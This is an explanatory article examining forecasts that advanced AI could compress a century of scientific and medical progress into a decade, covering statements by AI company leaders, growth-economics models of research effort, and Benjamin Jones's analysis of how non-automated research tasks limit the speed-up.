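# Forecasting the scientific discoveries that advanced AI could make, and what they would be worth

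## What exactly is being predicted?

Forecasts of AI-driven discovery concern how much faster science, medicine and technology would advance if machines did most of the reading, reasoning, designing, coding and analysing that people now do in research. The best-known forecasts come from the heads of three companies that build large AI models: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI. They have predicted an end to most disease, a repaired climate and a century of progress in biology in about a decade. Doctors and drug-company executives have objected, some of them strongly. Part of the disagreement is about evidence, but a fair amount comes from the wording, because "cure" can mean several things and a ten-year forecast depends on when the ten years begin.

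### The original predictions

The most detailed prediction dates from October 2024, when Amodei guessed in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could deliver "the next 50-100 years of biological progress in 5-10 years", which he called the "compressed 21st century". The speed-up (the factor by which AI multiplies the rate of progress) is ten if 50 years of progress take 5 years, or if 100 years take 10. But the ranges also allow a speed-up of five, if 50 years of progress take 10 years, or of twenty, if 100 years take 5.

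A "year of progress" is also an odd unit, since nobody will observe the century that human biologists would have had on their own. Amodei gets around this by asking what "10 CRISPRs and 50 CAR-Ts" would bring. (CRISPR is a method for editing genes, and CAR-T therapy reprograms a patient's own immune cells to attack a cancer.) He also lists checkable outcomes: reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, cuts of 95% or more in both cancer cases and deaths, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He warns that he has no rigorous method behind the list and that it will almost certainly prove wrong in the details.

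Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, said in an April 2025 interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the end of disease was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so". In that statement he didn't mention any future kind of AI that has to arrive first, so a listener would naturally count the decade from the interview, to about 2035.

In *The Intelligence Age*, a blog post of 23 September, Altman (2024) listed "fixing the climate" among several "astounding triumphs", along with a space colony and the discovery of all of physics. He wrote that these would come "incrementally" and "eventually become commonplace", in a sentence that the technology writer Siegler quotes. Siegler thought that such vague timelines carried little risk of under-delivery. Elsayed-Ali (2025) expects AI to help with climate targets, but still counted the passage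 among Silicon Valley's "wildly optimistic predictions". The closest Altman came to giving a date was for AI itself. He thought superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days", a line that Morris (2024) highlighted in the *Fortune* article *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*. Three thousand days from the post would end in December 2032, but Altman did not say how long after superintelligence it would take to fix the climate.

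### What Amodei and Altman have said since

Amodei still forecast in 2026 that AI would cure cancer, although he no longer thought the promise worked as a slogan. Some press coverage reported that he had called it a cliché. The word comes from a long post on X on 15 August 2026, in a passage about publicity that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. Amodei argued that a "glitzy marketing campaign" would not win back public trust, because the claim that AI will cure cancer is by now "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and most people think it deceptive. His next sentence was "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer." He also conceded that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that they have not yet delivered on their big promises. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) adds that he spoke of "early glimmers"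 in biology and medicine and committed to making no empty promises until there were real accomplishments.

The forecast returned within two weeks, when The News International's *Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026) reported his view that AI could help to cure most human diseases in five to ten years. Mion's *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026) reported the same range in September, after Anthropic's model Claude had found what may be a new mechanism for editing genes. On 10 November, Anthropic began marketing its shares to the public. Constantin's *Can AI cure cancer?* (2026) reports that, in the company's video for investors, Amodei named cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness and said that they "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade".

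That is much stronger than what he wrote in 2024. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* compares the two. In the essay, Amodei wrote that some rare and difficult cancers might persist. He expected Alzheimer's to become preventable but thought that existing damage might be very hard to reverse. He included heart disease only under "improved treatment of most other ailments". He guessed that most mental illness "can probably be cured", but was unsure about conditions that involve the structure of the brain. In the video, he covers all four with a single phrase. A company selling shares has reasons to prefer the bolder version, and Amodei wrote in 2024 that AI companies that talk up the benefits "can come off like propagandists". In their letter to the same investors, Anthropic's seven founders made the softer claim that AI could "bring cures for major diseases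 within reach".

Altman has shifted towards predictions about research speed in general. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay of June 2025, he wrote hypothetically of doing "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", referring mainly to research on AI. He expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s and thought that, given good governance, people could then "theoretically have anything else". The essay does not mention climate. That November, Business Today (2025) reported that OpenAI expected AI systems to make small scientific discoveries by 2026 and major breakthroughs by 2028. In its account of Altman's hopes, the climate item had narrowed to climate modelling. In June 2026 he predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence by 2030, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026).

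### When the clock starts

Amodei's five to ten years start when what he calls powerful AI arrives, not in 2024. By this he means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can work through text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet, as a remote employee would. It can carry out tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, but it can control laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. Its owners can run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, working separately or together. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

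In 2024 Amodei thought that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or much later. On the early schedule, he put the medical results 7 to 12 years away, between 2031 and 2036. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he repeated his definition of powerful AI almost word for word and wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away. Adding five to ten years for the medical results moves the window to between 2032 and 2038.

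The sentence in the investor video has no such condition. "Less than a decade" from November 2026 means before November 2036. To agree with the essay, powerful AI would have to exist already if the compressed century takes ten years, or arrive by 2031 if it takes five. Someone who thinks powerful AI is fifteen years away can accept everything in the 2024 essay and still reject the 2026 statement.

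Nobody will be able to say exactly when the forecast period began, either, because the definition of powerful AI has many parts and a model can satisfy some of them years before others. Amodei gives proving unsolved theorems as one example of the required intelligence. In January 2026 he wrote that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, yet he still placed powerful AI in the future. Models have progressed much further on such problems since then. If ten years pass without a cure for cancer, a forecaster who predicted one in that time could always reply that powerful AI arrived later than assumed.

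### Planes, pilots and five limits

Amodei thinks powerful AI, if it existed, would speed up scientific discovery but could not solve every problem within seconds or days, because somebody would still have to build the hardware and run the experiments. He finds it just as implausible that extra intelligence would add very little because real-world data and social obstacles already limit the pace. He can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very clever people would make a drastic difference.

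Amodei borrows an example from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots. If it has 100 planes and 60 pilots, one more pilot lets one more plane fly. If it has 100 planes and 100 pilots, one more pilot adds little. Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input, with everything else held fixed, the marginal return to that input. Amodei wants people to ask about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much faster we reach a goal if we add more or better thinking and change nothing else. In the fully staffed air force, the planes are the bottleneck, the part that limits the whole process however much the other parts improve.

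Constantin notes that Anthropic's founders told investors the company's work can cut the writing of clinical trial reports "from months to minutes". If a trial follows patients for four years and staff then spend three months on the report, instant writing would shorten the whole process by about 6%, because the four years of follow-up would remain.

Amodei names five factors that can limit what more intelligence can achieve. He thinks most of these limits loosen over time, because intelligence can be used to remove obstacles as well as to work around them.

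| Limiting factor | Amodei's examples | What more intelligence might do about it in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals run at a fixed speed, and many experiments have to follow one another | Invent laboratory methods that replace animal experiments |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them | Speed up the building of a bigger accelerator |
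| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict far ahead in a chaotic system, such as three bodies that orbit one another | Provide better measuring tools in biology; very little for chaotic systems |
| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements on clinical trials; the regulations and fears that held back nuclear power and supersonic flight | Improve the trial system, or help to create places with less bureaucracy |
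| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum of energy | Nothing |

He expects AI to be heavily bottlenecked at first and to gradually find ways around the other limits. He is open to a thousand years of biological progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one, because experiments take time and researchers must repeat them a certain number of times to learn what they cannot deduce.

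The list's weakness is that Amodei does not estimate how much each factor slows research today or how soon AI would reduce that effect. He also calls the list itself a guess. Two people could agree on all five factors and still predict very different speed-ups, such as twofold and twentyfold.

### From an idea to a treated patient

The other ambiguity is in what counts as success. A discovery passes through four stages before it changes many lives:

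1. Idea: someone proposes a molecule, a mechanism or a design that ought to work.
2. Tested result: an experiment, a clinical trial or a check of the proof confirms that it does.
3. Usable product: a manufacturer can make it, and regulators, where they have a say, allow its sale.
4. Wide use: most of the people who could benefit actually have it.

Delays can occur anywhere along this path. Biologists had known since the 1980s that CRISPR was part of the immune system of bacteria, but by Amodei's account it took another 25 years for people to have the idea of using it to edit genes. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 took nine months to reach approval, mostly because of testing and permission, and he argues that about two should have been enough. Nuclear power has been usable for decades, but he says regulations and misplaced fears have greatly reduced its impact. He expects this to be less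 of a problem in medicine, because doctors and patients generally do take up new drugs once companies have developed them.

The wordings of the disease forecast refer to different stages. AI could "help" to cure most diseases just by suggesting promising molecules, and cures could be "within reach" once a few of those molecules had done well in early trials. An approved drug is a cure in the ordinary sense, at least for people who can get it. But a disease becomes a relic of the past only when hardly anyone has it any more. Amodei clearly had this last stage in mind in 2024 as well, because he hoped that today's children would grow up to hear of disease the way we hear of scurvy or smallpox. He separated the stages for infectious disease, predicting reliable prevention and treatment and adding that worldwide eradication would depend on poverty and inequality.

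Much of the medical criticism concerns the steps between an idea and a cure. After the investor video came out, Germany's former health minister Karl Lauterbach called it impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years. Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* reports that sceptical pharmaceutical executives and medical experts argue AI cannot bypass lengthy drug development, clinical trials and regulatory approval. If they are right, cures will arrive later than Amodei says, but their objection gives no reason to doubt that AI will multiply the number of good ideas by ten.

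Altman's climate prediction has the same structure, but its last stage is longer. A design for a better battery or reactor doesn't affect emissions until people have built it in very large numbers, and "fixing the climate" can only refer to the world after they have done so.

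## Why might more research labour produce a century of progress in a decade?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) tried to calculate whether AI could produce the compressed century that Amodei had offered as a guess. They concluded that a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not, unless the world agrees to slow AI development down. They argue that AI could multiply the world's research effort millions of times over within ten years. Using a standard formula from growth economics, they estimate that this effort would produce more than a century of progress, even as new ideas become harder to find.

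The basic calculation estimates how much extra thinking it would take to make a century of progress in a decade, and whether AI could supply it. It leaves out laboratories, clinical trials and particle accelerators. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that physical experiments and equipment would slow progress, but argue that AI could design much better experiments, replace some of them with simulations and eventually run the rest with robots.

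### How fast research effort could grow

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year worldwide. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI's contribution by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would contribute as much. AI reaches parity when it adds as much as doubling the human research workforce would. They think this is likely within two decades and quite possible within one.

They expect the AI share to grow at least 25-fold a year from then on, a figure they get by multiplying two trends. The first is efficiency. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 for a million tokens (word fragments) from its model GPT-3.5. By early 2025, a model that scored better on a broad test of knowledge cost about $0.04 per million tokens, a 500-fold fall in under three years, or roughly tenfold a year. The second trend is the computing power available for running models, which grows about 2.5-fold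 a year. Together, these trends mean the companies could run 25 times as many copies of the same model each year as the year before.

The world has about ten million working researchers. At parity, AI would add the equivalent of another ten million. A year later, there would be 10.4 million human researchers and AI would add the equivalent of 250 million more. Two years before parity, AI would have added the equivalent of only about 16,000, too few to detect in economy-wide statistics. If AI research effort grows anywhere near this fast, the lack of a visible speed-up before parity is only weak evidence against the argument.

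MacAskill and Moorhouse consider 25-fold too low, because companies could use the gains to run smarter models rather than more of them. But their conclusion doesn't depend on that figure. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop getting bigger and AI gets no boost from improving itself. Each year, algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient and the computing power for running models doubles, so research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over a decade.

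### Checking the growth rates against 2026 data

The figure for computing power has held up well. According to the research group Epoch AI, which tracks sales of AI chips, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). Total available capacity has grown an estimated 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster still, rising 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power rose 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*).

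The tenfold gain in efficiency is shakier, because it is based on prices, which also fall for other reasons. Prices have certainly fallen that fast. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the price of a given level of performance was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a fall of 5-fold to 10-fold, and a 2026 paper by Emberson and Roodman puts the average since 2023 at 13-fold a year. Part of the fall comes from competition between sellers, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*. Another part comes from better chips, which the 2.5-fold growth in computing power already includes, so multiplying the two numbers counts the better chips twice.

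Genewein and colleagues use a conservative estimate of about threefold a year for the gain in algorithms alone. A footnote by MacAskill and Moorhouse implies a similar number. It describes a relation in which halving the cost of running a model takes about four times as much effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). Effective training compute grows about tenfold a year, so running costs would fall only about 3.2-fold a year.

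Three times 2.5 is 7.5, and three times Li's 4.6 is about 14. For copies of a fixed model, a figure in that range looks like a better estimate than 25, though it is still above the fivefold growth in the conservative scenario.

It is harder to believe that fivefold growth would last for ten years after parity, because the record of falling running costs doesn't yet cover a decade. The conservative scenario also oddly assumes that a shortage of electricity stops training runs from growing while the computing power for running models still grows a thousandfold. If that growth stopped too, better algorithms alone would multiply research effort by about 10,000 instead of ten million.

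Research would also have to compete for chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that research's share of computing power stays roughly constant. But *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, so other customers could outbid researchers.

### The formula that turns effort into progress

Economists call a formula that links research inputs to technological progress an idea production function. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this one:

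growth of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

- **A** is the level of technology. Nobody can count ideas directly, so economists usually measure A by total factor productivity (TFP), the output that an economy gets from each unit of combined labour and capital.
- **S** is research effort, here the number of researchers, human or machine.
- **α** (alpha) is a constant for the general productivity of research. It cancels out in a comparison of two growth paths.
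- **λ** (lambda) captures "stepping on toes", the loss from duplicated work when more researchers work at the same time. If λ were 1, ten times the researchers would make progress ten times as fast. At λ = 0.75 they make it only 5.6 times as fast.
- **β** (beta) captures "fishing out", the tendency of new ideas to need more effort as the easier ones run out. At β = 2.4, doubling the level of technology cuts the growth that the same researchers can produce to about a fifth.

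With a fixed number of researchers, growth in this model gradually falls towards zero. It stays steady only if research effort rises fast enough to offset the fishing out, which happens when λ times the growth rate of S equals β times the growth rate of A. Research effort that grows 4% a year therefore supports technological growth of 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. At that rate, A rises about 3.5-fold in a hundred years. MacAskill and Moorhouse define this rise as a century of progress, so a century of progress in a decade means a 3.5-fold rise in ten years.

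### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

The case for a large β comes mainly from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). Many growth models had assumed that a constant number of researchers could keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate. The paper tests this assumption by checking whether research productivity, defined as the growth rate divided by research effort, stayed constant over time.

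In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity had fallen almost everywhere they looked. They estimate that American research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year. If ideas had remained equally easy to find, total factor productivity would now be growing about 23 times as fast as it did then. Its growth has instead slowed somewhat, so research productivity for the whole economy has fallen 41-fold.

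Research productivity has fallen within individual fields as well as across the economy. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity has declined by roughly 5% a year for crop yields and for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. It fell in more than 85% of the companies in the sample. New fields might make up for the decline in older ones, but the economy-wide fall is evidence against this, because that figure would include gains from new fields.

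Clancy's review of the debate, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, found few exceptions to the general decline in research productivity and considerable agreement about the data, but he is less sure about the cause. Discoveries may simply have become harder to make, but institutions could also be at fault. Companies have retreated from basic science, researchers are older, and the pursuit of citations may discourage unusual work. An AI researcher would not necessarily have those problems. If they explain much of the decline, β = 2.4 is too pessimistic for AI.

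The estimate of β also depends on the value assumed for λ. With λ = 1, meaning no duplicated work, Bloom and colleagues get a β of 3.1 for 1930 to 2015. With λ = 0.75, β drops to 2.4, because duplication accounts for part of the decline and fishing out accounts for less of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume λ = 0.75, following Bloom and colleagues, and admit that the two effects are hard to separate in data for a whole economy. They also cite earlier work by Jones and Williams, which gives some evidence that λ is above 0.5.

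The historical S doesn't quite match the S in the forecast, either. Bloom and colleagues calculated the number of "effective researchers" by taking American spending on research and development, plus software, books, music and films, and dividing it by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. Much research money buys equipment and materials, so their measure includes these as well as researchers' work, whereas the AI researchers in the forecast contribute only thinking.

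### Why the answer is about 620

MacAskill and Moorhouse work out the research effort for a century in a decade in three steps:

1. Progress has to become ten times as fast, so S^0.75 must rise tenfold. S itself must then rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5.
2. Technology now grows 12.5% a year instead of 1.25%, and the easier ideas run out ten times as quickly. To keep up the pace, research effort must grow 40% a year instead of 4%. Over ten years that multiplies it by 1.4^10, or about 29.
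3. Multiplying 21.5 by 29 gives about 620.

The first step would immediately raise the total from ten million human researchers to 215 million. After ten years, the total would be about six billion.

Research effort would rise gradually rather than jump 21.5-fold overnight. The early years would therefore contribute little, and effort would have to end up more than 21.5 times its starting level. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that it would need to grow by around 100% a year, or about a thousandfold over the decade.

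The equation also has an exact solution. If A and S both start at 1 and technology initially grows 1.25% a year, then A^2.4 after ten years equals 1 + 0.03 × (the area under the curve of S^0.75 over those years). For A to reach 3.5, S has to grow by about 120% a year, or about 2,700-fold in total. Calculating in yearly steps gives roughly the lower figure of 100%.

The conservative forecast is that research effort will grow ten-million-fold, so it hardly matters which of these numbers is right. With that growth, the exact solution gives about 280 years of progress in a decade, close to the "over three hundred years" that MacAskill and Moorhouse report. Even if computing power stops growing and better algorithms multiply effort only 10,000-fold, a thousandth of the forecast, the decade brings about 125 years of progress.

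MacAskill and Moorhouse also add a safety margin by supposing that delays from experiments and equipment multiply the required increase by ten, from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. They compare this with forecasts that start at ten billion-fold, although their table for the conservative scenario gives ten million-fold. Even the smaller figure is a thousand times the requirement. Reasoning alone cannot establish whether a factor of ten is close to enough to account for all the world's laboratory work.

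The margin is so large that modest errors in the inputs wouldn't change the conclusion. A critic has to show that the formula doesn't hold, or that "research effort" and "progress" don't mean what they seem to.

### Does a copy of a model count as a researcher?

AI will soon be able to work more hours than human researchers do. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many agents could run on the computing hardware produced over the next two years. Running the most capable models day and night, these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With cheaper models, they would match about eight billion. The 215 million researchers in the first step of the calculation fall within the range for the most capable models. However, most of the agents would do work other than research, and Li and Bye count only hours,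 noting that quality varies.

For a November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Kelly Hong gave six models, including the strongest public ones, real tasks from Epoch's work. None did them well enough to meet Epoch's standard for an employee. The result is relevant here because Epoch is a research organisation, but it comes from a single small employer.

Suppose that a copy of a model does only a thousandth of the useful research that a person does. Matching human research effort then takes a thousand times as many copies, so it happens later, but AI research effort grows just as fast afterwards. Any constant discount like this changes only the starting date, so MacAskill and Moorhouse can be vague about how good today's models are. Their argument does require models to eventually become able to do almost all the thinking in research, because adding copies can't make up for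 a missing skill, such as choosing promising research questions.

The more serious doubt is about what happens after parity. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that research effort then grows in line with the number of copies, though they concede that there is room for disagreement. Copies of one model share the same training and presumably many of the same blind spots, so ten thousand of them may well try the same few approaches, whereas ten thousand people would bring different educations and hunches to the problem. That would mean a lower λ in the formula.

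MacAskill and Moorhouse also give an argument in the other direction, drawn from work by Ekerdt and Wu. The most talented people tend to go into research first, so a growing profession recruits people less suited to it. Ekerdt and Wu attribute about half of the apparent stepping on toes to this decline in average ability. Copies of an AI model are all equally able, so λ might be closer to 1 for AI. Which effect is larger probably depends on how well people can make copies work on different things, and nobody has measured that at close to the relevant scale.

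### What if λ changes at enormous scale?

Bloom and colleagues observed a 23-fold rise in research effort over roughly eight decades. In the conservative scenario, research effort rises ten million-fold in one decade, from ten million researchers to the equivalent of 100 trillion. An exponent chosen to fit the first rise is unlikely to also describe the second.

The forecast can still hold with a lower λ, as long as λ stays constant. If λ is 0.5, and β is reduced to 1.6 so that the formula still gives 1.25% growth for the past, the decade brings about 220 years of progress. The result falls below a century only if λ is below about 0.27, and at that value doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by only about 20%.

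The more worrying possibility is that λ keeps falling as the number of researchers rises. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss this in a footnote and credit the point to the economist Philip Trammell. A growing population of AI researchers would presumably start with the work that is easiest to divide up. After a while there would be almost nothing useful for an extra researcher to do, because the remaining work consists of steps that have to follow one another. To represent this, they replace the power of S with its logarithm:

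growth of A = θ × ln(S)

Here θ (theta) is a constant, unrelated to any measure of bottlenecks. The units of S are chosen so that a small increase in effort today has the same effect as before, as if λ were 0.75. The two formulas therefore agree for small changes, and it would be hard to distinguish them using data from the recent past.

The two formulas give very different results for large changes in effort. Each tenfold increase in effort multiplies the pace of progress by 5.6 in the original formula, before accounting for fishing out, but adds only about 1.7 times today's pace in the logarithmic one. After seven such increases, a ten-millionfold rise in effort, progress is about 178,000 times as fast as today under the original formula and 13 times as fast under the logarithmic one.

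The footnote reports growth of 19.6% a year, about 13 times the current rate of 1.5%, and concludes that the case for a tenfold speed-up "no longer seems clear". The case is somewhat weaker than that, because the 13-fold speed-up applies only at the end of the decade, once the full ten-million-fold increase in effort is in place. If effort rises steadily from parity, the average speed-up is about sevenfold, and the decade brings about 70 years of progress.

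The 70-year estimate also assumes no fishing out, because the logarithmic formula omits it. Including it with β = 2.4 reduces the total to a little under 40 years. That figure is rough, since 2.4 came from fitting a different formula to data.

| How progress responds to effort | Years of progress in ten years, if effort rises ten million-fold |
|---|---|
| Power law, λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 | about 280 |
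| Power law, λ = 0.5 and β = 1.6 | about 220 |
| Logarithmic, without fishing out | about 70 |
| Logarithmic, with β = 2.4 | just under 40 |

Even the speed-up in the last row, nearly fourfold, would be extraordinary by historical standards. But a century of progress in a decade requires an average speed-up of ten, and more computing power would hardly help to reach it. Under the logarithmic formula without fishing out, effort would have to rise about 30 billion-fold.

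Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The logarithmic formula is as much an assumption as the power law, and MacAskill and Moorhouse offer it as an illustration. It does show that their huge margin exists only if extra researchers remain useful in numbers no one has tried.

### Is TFP a fair measure of science?

Defining a century of progress as a 3.5-fold rise in TFP is precise but strange, because TFP can change for reasons unrelated to technology. Clancy cites an analysis by Vollrath, who attributes part of the American slowdown since 2000 to consumers spending more on services and workers moving house less often. A great discovery, such as a theorem or a new particle, may also add nothing to TFP for decades.

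More direct measures of science are not obviously better, but most of them suggest that progress takes more effort than it used to. Clancy reports that the share of Nobel Prizes awarded for discoveries published in the preceding 20 years has fallen from nearly 90% before the 1970s to about half. Scientists asked to compare pairs of prizewinning discoveries show no clear preference for recent ones, even though the number of researchers has grown greatly. The share of citations going to recent papers has also fallen since the 1960s. Clancy notes that each of these measures has flaws, and none of them gives a value of λ or β for the formula.

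Researchers also disagree about whether to measure progress in percentages. American corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year between 1980 and 2008, while research effort stayed roughly constant. Because the yield grew from about 100 bushels per acre to 150, the same annual gain fell from 1.5% to 1.0%. Bloom and colleagues would call this a decline in research productivity, but their critics see no decline because the same research effort added the same number of bushels each year.

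The forecast depends heavily on whether a century of progress means the same percentage growth as the last century or the same absolute gain. At 1.25% a year, a century of growth multiplies A by 3.5. Matching the last century's absolute gain would raise A by only about 70%, because A began that century at less than a third of today's level. Under the exact solution, that would take about 100 times the research effort, instead of 2,700 times. Even the logarithmic formula with fishing out comes close to a 70% rise.

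TFP also sets a higher bar because a new technology raises it only once companies use the technology. The historical growth of 1.25% a year therefore depended on the building, selling and training that followed the ideas. By this measure, a century of progress in a decade would mean productivity growing by about 13% a year. If factories and hospitals took much longer than a decade to adopt new discoveries, AI researchers could make a century's worth of them without productivity growing that fast.

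TFP is also an average over the whole economy, so MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that enough progress in fields such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology could produce a century of progress even if there were none in medicine or high-energy physics. This makes their forecast easier to defend, but it also means that their forecast could be right even if Amodei's forecast about disease is wrong.

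## How much do the steps that AI cannot do hold back the rest?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for slow experiments by requiring ten times as much research effort. This adjustment is enough only if extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. If it can't, progress has a limit that even a billion more AI researchers would not raise. That limit depends on how much of the research process AI leaves unchanged.

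*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) opens with Amodei's question about the marginal returns to intelligence and answers it with a formula for how much the steps AI cannot do hold back the rest. (This is Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University, not the Charles Jones who co-wrote *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*) The answer depends heavily on one number that nobody has measured well.

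### Research as a set of tasks

Jones treats research as a set of tasks, such as choosing a question, designing an experiment, running it and analysing the data. In his model, people can do all these tasks and machines can do some. His "machines" include microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI. A laboratory gives a task to a machine only if the machine gets at least as much done per dollar as a person.

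Three quantities then determine how much AI speeds up the work:

- **Automation share** is the fraction of research tasks that machines perform.
- **Machine productivity** is how much the machines get done at those tasks. AI can raise it by being cleverer, faster or simply cheaper.
- **The complementarity parameter, θ** (theta), describes how strongly the weakest tasks hold back the others.

Choosing a value of θ amounts to choosing how to average productivity across tasks. If a team has a productivity of 1 at both designing experiments and running them, the average is 1 however it is calculated. If AI then raises the productivity of design to 100, the arithmetic average rises to 50.5, but the harmonic average, which is the number of values divided by the sum of their reciprocals, rises only to 2 / (1/100 + 1/1), or 1.98. Even with infinitely productive design, the harmonic average would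 be only 2, while the arithmetic average would be infinite.

The harmonic average is the right one for tasks that must be done in sequence. If an experiment takes a day to design and a day to run, a team finishes one every two days. With instant design it finishes one every day, and it can't go any faster unless experiments also take less time to run. Even infinite speed at one step therefore gives only a finite gain, a point Jones makes in a talk that the San Francisco Fed published as *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026).

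His formula covers the whole family of averages:

research output = (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

Here r is the output at each task. If θ is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic average, and if θ is −1, it gives the harmonic average. As θ falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the output of the slowest task. Jones assumes that θ is below zero, so a task with no output stops the whole project, just as a rocket cannot take off without an engine.

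The formula describes a fixed division of labour, but a laboratory can also move its money. Suppose that it spent half its budget on designing experiments and half on running them. When design becomes instant and free, each experiment takes half as long, and the savings pay for twice as many people to run them. Progress becomes four times as fast, rather than twice. With θ at −1, Jones's results for infinitely productive machines all follow from one rule:

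maximum speed-up = 1 / u²

where u is the share of today's research spending that goes to tasks that AI neither takes over nor improves. In the example u is one half, which gives 4.

### How far infinite intelligence would get

Statistics from the United States and other rich countries suggest that about two thirds of research spending pays for people, so Jones assigns the remaining third to machines. He then asks what would happen if machines became infinitely good at various parts of research.

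| Tasks at which machines become infinitely productive | Spending on all other tasks (u) | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of today's machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 |
| All of today's machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 |
| All of today's machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 |
| All of today's machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 |

The 1.44 figure is a more realistic estimate than 2.25 of what better AI could do without taking over any human work. Much of the non-human third pays for buildings, materials, electricity and instruments, and better AI does not make a telescope collect more light.

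The same caution applies to the figure of 225, which holds only if accelerators and centrifuges become infinitely productive as well as AI. If AI improves only half of the machine tasks and takes over 90% of the human ones, the unimproved equipment still accounts for a sixth of today's spending and the remaining human work for a fifteenth. These shares add up to 7/30, which lowers the maximum speed-up from 225 to about 18.

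Making a century of progress in a decade requires a tenfold speed-up, so u must be below about 0.32. Jones concludes that AI would have to take over roughly half of all human research tasks before a tenfold speed-up became possible, and the rule gives 53%. If half of the machine tasks stay as they are, AI would have to take over 78% of human research tasks.

Beyond that threshold, the productivity that machines need falls quickly as AI takes over more tasks. Jones assumes for this calculation that people currently perform half of all research tasks. If AI takes over 60% of them, machines have to become about 100 times as productive to speed up progress tenfold. At 80% they have to become only about 10 times as productive, and at 100% only 4.4 times. But if machines were no better than today's, complete automation would speed up progress only 2.25-fold.

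A 1% gain in machine productivity speeds up progress by about a third of 1%, because machines account for about a third of spending. The effect shrinks as the machines improve, since the laboratory then spends a smaller share of its budget on the tasks they do well.

Jones applies his model to Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If θ is −1 and more than half of human research tasks cannot be done on a computer, millions of geniuses running at a hundred times human speed would not speed up research tenfold. However, the model does not rule out the compressed century. Jones thinks AI could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where almost all of the work is thinking, but only modestly in drug development or particle physics.

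All these multiples apply when the AI first arrives. For outcomes measured in percentages, such as productivity growth, Jones expects the multiples to fall later as new ideas become harder to find ("fishing out").

### How strong are the bottlenecks in practice?

The value of −1 comes mainly from a 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Jones. They fitted the averaging formula separately to research teams in each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, to see how a team's result depends on its stronger and weaker members. Jones reports that the estimated θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field.

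This is evidence that research has weak links, but it is only indirect evidence about AI, because the study varied people and Jones's cases vary machines. He says in a footnote that the same analytic principles apply. They may, but a weak co-author can hold back a paper for reasons that have little to do with why a slow laboratory would hold back research. People also differ by far less than a factor of a million, so we can infer little from the estimate about what happens when one input grows a millionfold and the others don't grow at all.

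Jones also draws on Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that gives the speed of a whole system as a weighted harmonic average of the speeds of its parts, which is exactly θ = −1. He adds that if one failed step ruins the project, θ cannot be above zero. For the same reason, he warns against reading too much into exam scores. An exam score is an arithmetic average, so a model can score 98% even though failing at the other 2% may ruin a research project.

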